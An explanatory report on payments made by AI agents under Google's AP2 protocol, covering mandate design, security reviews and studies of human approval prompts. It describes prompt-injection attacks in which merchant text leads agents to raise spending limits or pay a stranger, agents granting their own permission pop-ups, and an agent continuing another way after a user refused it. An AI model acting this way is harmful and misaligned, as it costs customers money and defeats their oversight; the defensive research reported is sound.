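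An electricity bill usually varies, so the supplier normally collects it by direct debit or by charging a stored card. The customer agrees to this once, and the supplier's later charges need no new approval. In return, the customer has eight weeks to claim a refund if the agreement didn't state the exact amount and the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected. A bank may also skip the check for payees the customer has listed as trusted.

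These rules predate AI agents and don't mention them. An agent that pays the bill next Tuesday acts for the customer, so the supplier doesn't start the payment. On a plain reading, the customer would have to approve the final amount on Tuesday, unless an exception such as the trusted list applies. Approving an instruction such as "pay the bill if it is under 130 euros" in advance probably isn't enough, because it doesn't include an exact amount.

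### What a mandate signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for purchases made by AI agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that today's payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent does it, the merchant can't tell whether the customer authorised the purchase or the agent misunderstood the request, and it is unclear who should bear the loss if something goes wrong.

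Version 0.1 covered card payments with the customer present, according to AP2's roadmap. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added payments in the customer's absence. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five parties:

- The shopping agent finds the product and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the order and sells the goods.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
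- The merchant's payment processor handles the charge.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the customer what they are agreeing to and collects their consent.

One company can play several or all of these roles. The trusted surface must not run on a language model, because the protocol treats every party that does as a potential attacker. The other parties' checks must also run in ordinary code.

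The protocol has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate records what the customer is buying, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate records the amount, the payee and the card. The credential provider and the payment processor check it, and the card network may too. Because of this split, the companies that handle the payment don't need to see what the customer is buying.

The merchant first signs the finished order:

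c = Sign(merchant's key, order)

Both mandates then include a digest of c:

checkout mandate = Sign(K, ⟨c, H(c)⟩)

payment mandate = Sign(K, ⟨H(c), payee, amount, card⟩)

where K is the key of whoever approves the purchase and H is the digest function. Since H(c) has to be the same in both, nobody can attach the payment to a different order.

K can belong to the customer or to the company that provides the agent. If it belongs to the company, the merchant must rely on the company's claim that the customer agreed. The worked examples in AP2's *Payment Mandate* use a provider's key for the mandate that sets the customer's limits.

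### The 120-euro bill with the customer present

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out both ways of paying. If the customer is there, the electricity bill would go through like this:

1. The agent asks the electricity company for the bill, and the company returns a signed order for 120 euros.
2. The agent gets a list of the customer's cards from the credential provider and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, which shows them to the customer and asks for a fingerprint.
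4. The trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the electricity company, which checks that the mandate matches its order and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the company each send back a signed receipt.

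The customer has approved an exact amount and payee, much as in dynamic linking. The bank may still ask for its own confirmation, which the customer gives on a trusted surface. According to AP2 itself, an ordinary checkout on the merchant's page could often replace this procedure, since the customer is there anyway.

### The same bill with the customer away

If the customer will be away, they approve limits in advance in an "open" checkout mandate and an "open" payment mandate. When the bill arrives, the agent fills in "closed" versions for the actual order and signs them with its own key. The open mandates specify the agent's key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without that key.

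In AP2, an open payment mandate can set limits such as a range of amounts, a list of payees, a list of cards and a range of dates. For a monthly bill, the customer could allow one payment a month, twelve in total, with a budget of 1,440 euros. An open checkout mandate can restrict the merchant and the items.

| | Customer present | Customer away |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer approves | This bill: 120 euros to the electricity company | Limits: up to 120 euros, to this company, before the end of the month |
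| Whose key signs the closed mandates | The customer's or the agent provider's | The agent's |
| What the other parties check | The mandates match the order | The same, and the order is within every limit |
| If the bill is 134 euros | The customer sees 134 euros and decides | The payment fails unless the customer approves it |

The merchant or the credential provider can also interrupt a payment and bring the customer back, for example if it isn't clear whether an order fits the limits.

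An open mandate should last no longer than the task requires. The ones in AP2's examples last an hour, but one for a bill due at the end of the month would have to last for weeks. A mandate's limits are optional. If it lists permitted payees, the credential provider must enforce the list, but a mandate without one is also valid.

### Verifiable Intent and Visa's protocol

Mastercard and Google jointly developed Verifiable Intent, which overlaps with AP2 and works with it but doesn't depend on it. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way the parties express and pass on the customer's consent, and Verifiable Intent as the way they prove it afterwards. Verifiable Intent ties the customer to a key, usually through a login on their device, and records the limits they set. It can show the merchant one part of the record and the card issuer another.

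Google and Mastercard have contributed the two designs to the FIDO Alliance, where the Payments Technical Working Group is developing standards for payments by agents. Kaushik wants to stop companies from creating incompatible ways to describe consent. AP2 is a published specification with sample code that anybody can use, but the shared standard is still in progress.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, covers less. The agent signs its web requests so that a merchant can tell a known agent from an unknown bot, but the signature doesn't show what the customer allowed the agent to buy. The electricity company would still need something like a mandate to know that the customer agreed to pay 120 euros.

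### Design: one approval, two payments

Suppose the agent sends the payment for the electricity bill and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Many programs would try again. If nobody keeps a record of used mandates, the customer pays twice, 240 euros in total, even though every signature is valid.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), who work at eBay, found in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* that version 0.1 of the specification required valid signatures and expiry times but didn't require the party checking a mandate to accept it only once. It also didn't strictly require a check that the mandate was being used for the intended merchant and task. Somebody who found a mandate in a system's logs could therefore use it again before it expired.

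The researchers simulated three kinds of attack: reusing a mandate in the same place, using it for a different task or merchant, and redirecting a request to a different destination. A checker that followed the specification stopped none of them. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers built the checker to look only at signatures and expiry times, and the attackers used genuine mandates. The result mainly shows what the specification left out.

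Their remedy adds two checks. The mandate carries a signed digest of its context,

H(task, agent, merchant, scope)

and the checker calculates the digest again from the request it has received. The mandate also carries a one-time number, which the checker records and refuses to accept again. Each check stopped only some of the attacks. The one-time number stopped a second payment to the same merchant but not a redirected one, and the context check did the reverse. Together they stopped every simulated attack without rejecting any legitimate payment.

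At 10,000 payments a second, the two checks added about 1.2 milliseconds to the 2.5 milliseconds needed for the signature. Lan and colleagues consider their checker compatible with AP2 as it stands, but somebody still has to put the context digest into the mandate before the customer signs.

AP2 version 0.2 ties each closed mandate to one signed order, which makes the mandate much harder to use at another merchant but doesn't fully prevent double payments. To stop an agent from using one open mandate for several orders, AP2 forbids it to present another closed mandate until it has received a rejection for the last. This rule works only if the shopping agent obeys it, yet the protocol elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. Limits on budgets and repeat payments also work only if the credential provider keeps track of earlier payments.

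Reviewers of version 0.2 still list mandate reuse as a threat. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, traces three flaws to the specification itself: it doesn't tie the customer's email address to a verified identity, doesn't ensure that one-time numbers are fresh, and doesn't enforce limits on payees. On the last point, the specification does require checks on any payee limit that a mandate contains, but a mandate can omit the limit.

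### Sample code: fourteen flaws

Louck's study, published in July 2026, found 33 flaws in three systems for commerce between agents: 11 in the agent server Coralos, 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents framework and 14 in the sample code for AP2 version 0.2.0. None of the flaws depends on which language model the agent uses, so a better model wouldn't remove them.

| Where the AP2 flaws come from | Number |
|---|---|
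| The specification | 3 |
| Both the Python and the Go sample code, or files they share | 8 |
| The Python sample code only | 3 |

Louck classes six of the 14 as faults in how the software checks and updates a payment's state. In one, the software checks that a payment token is unused and then marks it as used. If a second request arrives between these steps, both requests can succeed and the token pays twice. In tests of this kind of fault, a single process never paid twice. With two processes, 30% of attempts led to a double payment when the gap between the steps was 0.1 milliseconds, and 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. Precisely synchronised requests always led to a double payment.

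Another six are missing or faulty permission checks. For example, the merchant's tools answered a caller who had not logged in. The last two are the unverified email address and the logging of signed credentials. Louck found nearly all the AP2 flaws by reading the code, and demonstrated only the one in the merchant's tools on a running system.

To fix these problems without changing the platforms, Louck built PCAT, a program that sits between agents and commerce services. It checks who is calling, requires signed answers from registries, and looks up and marks a token in one step. PCAT blocked the four AP2 flaws that Louck tried on it and let through all 10,000 harmless requests. It cannot address six of the 14 flaws, including two of the three that come from the specification. Louck found and fixed four flaws in PCAT before releasing it, and recommends an independent review.

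Louck reported the flaws in July 2026. Google's reward programme for open-source software declined the AP2 reports, placing them in its "OT2/OT3" tier, so Louck filed three security advisories on GitHub. Eight of the flaws appear in the sample code for both languages, which suggests they are easy mistakes to make. Developers often start from sample code, but these flaws don't prove that any wallet or bank has the same ones.

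### Agent behaviour: a valid signature on the wrong limits

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't stop a misled agent that holds a valid mandate. Debi and colleagues tested this kind of failure on a shopping agent built around version 0.1. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), malicious content changed how the agent ranked products and made it leak the customer's data, even though the mandates were properly signed.

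Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a related failure with version 0.2. A customer asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than 50 dollars while they are away. A dishonest merchant supplies misleading information about prices and fees. The agent, whose safeguard has become too lax, drafts a mandate that allows up to 80 dollars and names no payee. The customer sees these terms, presented as room for extra costs at checkout, approves them and leaves. The merchant then charges 80 dollars for the camera, and the order, both mandates and all the signatures are genuine.

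The researchers propose that a fixed rule outside the model decide when to ask the customer again. They also propose that the agent's software treat a merchant's text as information about the product, never as a reason to raise a limit. They want the trusted surface to show the exact maximum, flag a missing payee, and reject any limit that goes beyond what the customer asked for. It can check a limit against the customer's request only if it receives that request directly from the customer. In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate, and the specification does not specify how the agent decides what to put in it.

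How often an agent falls for such tricks depends on the model. Louck tested eight models on Coralos, using a marketplace description that told the agent to pay into a stranger's account. In 180 trials per model, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always complied, GPT-4o complied 68% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Most of these models are well behind those available in late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. A mandate that named the electricity company as the only payee would have blocked the diverted payment whichever model the agent used.

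### Forty-eight threats, eight of them high

Aviv and colleagues published the broadest review of AP2 in August 2026. They split a payment into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records for disputes, and described five ways to deploy the protocol, such as a marketplace or a set of tools that the customer's and merchant's agents share. For each, they asked who could attack, where, with what access and for what purpose. This produced 48 threats:

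| What the attack corrupts | Threats |
|---|---|
| The agent's understanding of the purchase | 10 |
| Whose authority a signature represents | 9 |
| The software, tools and directories that the parties trust | 13 |
| The state of a payment, including whether someone has already used a mandate | 9 |
| The records that show who was responsible | 7 |

They scored each threat as

score = 0.97 × (S + A) / 2

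where S is a standard measure of severity from 0 to 10, and A, also from 0 to 10, measures how much the agent's autonomy, use of tools and similar features make the problem worse. The factor 0.97 reflects that the attacks exist only as demonstrations. Misleading content before signing has S = 8.3 and A = 6.5, which gives 7.2, in the "high" band. Eight threats reached that band in at least one deployment.

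Mandate reuse was not among them. Its severity is higher (S = 8.9), but A is only 4.0 with a single agent, so it scores 6.3, or "medium". The score rises to 6.7 when several agents work at once. The ranking therefore partly reflects a choice to give extra weight to problems specific to agents. A bank that cared only about the size of its losses might rank reuse above misleading content.

Eight independent experts applied the same scoring rules to a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the original band. This shows that the rules are clear enough for others to apply, but not that the scores predict which attacks criminals will choose.

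Aviv and colleagues could find no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own and demonstrated five attacks that together cover all eight high threats. Apart from the camera, these were:

- Software falls back to version 0.1, and loses the newer protections, because it checks the protocol's identifier loosely. The remedy is to require an exact match and otherwise refuse the payment.
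- A fraudster with a stolen card runs their own agent, which states that the cardholder has already passed the bank's extra check. The sample code accepts this statement without a signature. The remedy is to accept such claims only from an authorised source, inside the signed mandate.
- A credential provider that serves many merchants gives one merchant a token belonging to another's customer. The remedy is to label every record with its merchant and check the label.
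- In a set of shared tools, the software can't tell which server is answering or what role a caller has. The remedy is to tie each tool to one server and have callers sign their requests.

The researchers also built a scanner that looks for these threats in a developer's code. It found between half and all of the threats in their test system, depending on the deployment.

### Replay, relay or misuse

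Only some of these findings are replays, and the others call for different remedies.

| Finding | Kind of attack | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate pays twice | Replay | Design of version 0.1, and any later system that keeps no record |
| A mandate works for another merchant or task | Replay in a new setting | Design of version 0.1 |
| Two simultaneous requests use one token | Double use, close to a replay | Sample code |
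| Software falls back to an older version | Man-in-the-middle that changes a message | Loose checking in the agent's software |
| A credential provider hands out another merchant's token | Confused deputy | Deployment |
| An agent falsely states that the bank's check took place | False statement by a dishonest customer | Sample code |
| Misleading content shapes the order or the limits | Valid mandate used badly | Agent behaviour |

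None of the four reviews reports a relay in the strict sense. The restaurant fraud shows why AP2 makes one harder. If a dishonest waiter forwarded the jeweller's order to the diner's agent, it would carry the jeweller's signature, and the trusted surface would show a diamond ring. The diner would still have to notice the ring, and people may not read what they approve. If she had signed a mandate in advance for up to 30 euros at the restaurant, the payment would fail even if she noticed nothing.

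In the second case, the agent signs the closed mandate, so the merchant and the credential provider know that the customer isn't present. They rely on limits that the customer set earlier. An attacker gains little by faking the customer's presence, and more by influencing the limits or what the agent buys within them.

This protection applies only to payments that use mandates, so it doesn't cover those that agents make through a store's ordinary payment form. AP2 also doesn't cover contactless payments in shops, so it can't stop the relay malware that criminals use there.

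### Who would bear the loss

Mandates and receipts are also meant to serve as evidence in disputes. Someone recalculates the digests and checks that the order, the two mandates and the receipts are consistent. If they are, they count under AP2 as evidence of what the customer and the other parties saw. AP2 doesn't specify how long to keep the records, how to retrieve them or how to decide the dispute.

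The evidence may also be incomplete. Aviv and colleagues point out that a marketplace can appear in a mandate under its own name while a seller behind it sets the terms and the fees. If that seller causes a problem, the signatures identify only the marketplace. If the agent provider's key signed the mandate, the evidence of the customer's consent is only as reliable as the provider's records and the screen it showed the customer.

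Under EU law, a customer can deny having authorised a payment, and the bank's record that the card or app was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that they did. A signed mandate that states the limits would be much stronger evidence. It protects a merchant when a customer falsely claims that the agent acted alone, and it protects a customer when the agent goes beyond its limits. But it works against the customer who bought the camera, because their own approval allowed the merchant to charge 80 dollars.

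## Studies of approval: what a person's tap shows

The customer whose agent paid 80 dollars for a camera had set a maximum of 50, then approved the higher limit on their own screen. Many agent designs rely on this kind of approval for risky actions. The agent pauses, a message appears, and the person taps a button or touches a fingerprint sensor.

The device sets the presence and verification flags, and it can also sign a text, such as "pay 120 euros to the electricity company". The signature shows that the person's key signed those words.

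The signature produced by a person's tap doesn't show what the person read. It is evidence that they agreed to the signed text only if the screen showed that same text and they read it. To ensure that the two texts match, the display has to be one that the agent can't control. Nothing can ensure that the person reads it, so how much a tap proves also depends on how people behave.

### Why the display matters

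If the agent operates the screen, a tap may not come from a person. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports tests that showed permission pop-ups to phone-operating agents.

In these tests, the agents themselves granted between 21% (a GPT model) and 64% (a Gemini model) of the requests at the top three of the four risk levels. A fingerprint on separate hardware is much better evidence of a person, because the agent can't supply one.

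*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) proposes that the person start a payment on one device and confirm it on a second, which displays the details again. A formal analysis shows that the payment stays safe if an attacker controls one of the devices, provided the person compares the details. If the person confirms without comparing them, an attacker who controls the first device can change the payee. Even then, the protocol stops phishing, the use of stolen passwords, and attackers who control only the second device.

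Even the careless person in this analysis confirms only after starting a payment. When an agent makes the payments, prompts can arrive at any time, so the customer can't judge a prompt by remembering whether they have just started a payment.

The confirmation app also has to run on a different device from the banking app. *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking* explains that if both apps are on the same phone, an attacker who takes over the phone controls both. An agent that runs on the customer's phone could create the same problem.

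Comparing two screens isn't always enough either. In an attack staged for *User Confusion in Transaction Security* (2019), the bank's confirmation page and the second device both showed the fraudulent account number, so users could detect the change only by checking the original invoice. People must also understand the text. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), many cryptocurrency wallet users click through signing prompts, which show technical data that reveals little about what the signature will do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that approval dialogs can themselves misrepresent an action.

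### How often people say yes

The best usage records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about the plan's quality, not its safety, but they suggest that people do push back when a question is worth considering. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

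Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though self-reports may understate this. One interviewee said that prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

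This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues connect it to older research on security warnings, in which people paid less attention after repeated exposure. Repeated login prompts carry a similar risk. The administrator, for example, accepted one at night while trying to silence the phone.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was unclear because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files.

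### Who notices a bad request

For Anthropic's August article, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, and about one command in ten got past both the tester and the check.

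Anthropic has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts less. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The automated check did less well on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

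Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do ordinary tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, then asked them whether anything had seemed unusual. Participants who saw a single notice at the start detected a problem 8.6% of the time. A constant reminder raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25%.

In the travel task, the agent inflated a price to steer people towards another company. The interrupting alert raised detection there only from 7.9% to 15%, probably because checking an itinerary takes effort. Many people who missed the attacks trusted the agent more after seeing the alerts. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes for the three warnings, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall detection rate.

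People did much better in a small study for *IntegriScreen* (2020), a prototype that supervises what happens on a possibly compromised computer. Participants filled in payment forms while the computer tried to tamper with the forms, and they detected 51 of 56 attempts (91%) without any training in what to look for. They had just entered the account number and amount themselves, so they knew what the form should contain. A customer whose agent fills in the form doesn't have that memory.

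In experiments with Britain's open banking body, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) found that redesigning calls to action, the prompts that ask a customer to take the next step in a payment, could sharply reduce successful fraud. Traditional warnings had much weaker effects.

### Four ways to ask the same question

A request can look harmless on its own but complete an action the user has forbidden. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

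Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
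| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a plain statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen would show that the file was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user would then decide whether that broke the instruction.

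Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary had an adjusted benefit of 7.9 percentage points over the log, but the data are also compatible with no effect. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of forbidden requests. Half of all requests were forbidden, though, which is far more than a real customer would see.

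### Approving each action or setting limits first

Some designers want a new hardware-backed approval for each risky action, as in Ganesan's Agent Authenticator. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. The argument for this approach is that a misled agent can't produce the fingerprint, and the signature can't authorise a different action. The two-display analysis supports it if people compare the details.

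Others expect people to stop reading approval requests. South argues that approving each action by hand will become untenable as agents do more, and Anthropic and Perplexity have told US officials that approval fatigue is a core weakness. They prefer limits set in advance or an automated check. The Claude Code records support their concern, as does the drop from 17% to 5% over a long session.

The most direct test of these approaches is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

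One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven unwanted ones. The third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for those who were asked to approve each action and 54% for those who had help from the model. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the people who set rules and those who approved each action remained reliable.

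The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". When prompted, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action. For the lounge pass, the figures were 61% and 32%. Yan's data can't show why people with rules approved more. Participants in all three groups felt they had a high level of control.

This result is stronger evidence against broad rules than against narrow limits. A single spending rule can't distinguish the airport ride the user requested from the lounge pass, but a mandate that names a payee and a maximum amount can. Narrower rules would not have solved everything, since only 10 of 35 people chose a "never" rule for private data, which would have blocked two unwanted actions without stopping any useful one.

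Yan's first group also refused unwanted actions far more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, all in everyday language. Their results suggest that approving each action can work when requests are few and people understand them.

### Few prompts on a separate device

One compromise is to let ordinary software enforce narrow limits and ask a person only about actions that are unusual or hard to undo. Microsoft has argued that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system built this way. A model judges whether an action is irreversible or potentially harmful, and the system asks the user when the answer is unclear.

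Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence for the software half. They tested a program that tracks where each file came from and blocks actions that would break the user's instructions. It reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. With the program running, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

Suppose the electricity customer has signed a mandate for one payment a month of up to 130 euros to the electricity company. The 120-euro bill goes through without a prompt. When a planted instruction leads the agent to request a new refund account, the company sends a message to the customer's phone: "Send future refunds to a new account, ending 4821?" The text comes from the company's record of the request, so the agent can't reword it. The company changes the account only if it receives the phone's signature on that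 message.

A refusal also has to stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues rejected several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. In the electricity example, the company would have to reject the change however the agent tried to make it.

Researchers differ on what a system should learn from past approvals. Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could offer a rule for that recipient, for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a preference. Both positions can hold if the system asks about the new rule separately and the user reads the question.

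### Real money over months

No published experiment has tested narrow limits, rare prompts, a separate device and a plain summary together. The existing studies also leave out much of what would matter to the electricity customer. Yan's participants spent no real money, and Anthropic's testers couldn't damage anything by approving a command. People might be more careful with their own savings, or less careful after a year of only harmless prompts.

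Li and colleagues call for studies that follow people at work for weeks or months. Claude Code's records cover real work, but they come from people who use a coding agent, and they mostly show whether users approved a request, not whether users understood it.

How often prompts arrive could make a large difference. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but a customer who receives one prompt a month would take more than four years to see that many. Nobody has measured whether prompts that far apart dull people's attention in the same way, or whether people who see them so rarely would recognise one that was wrong.
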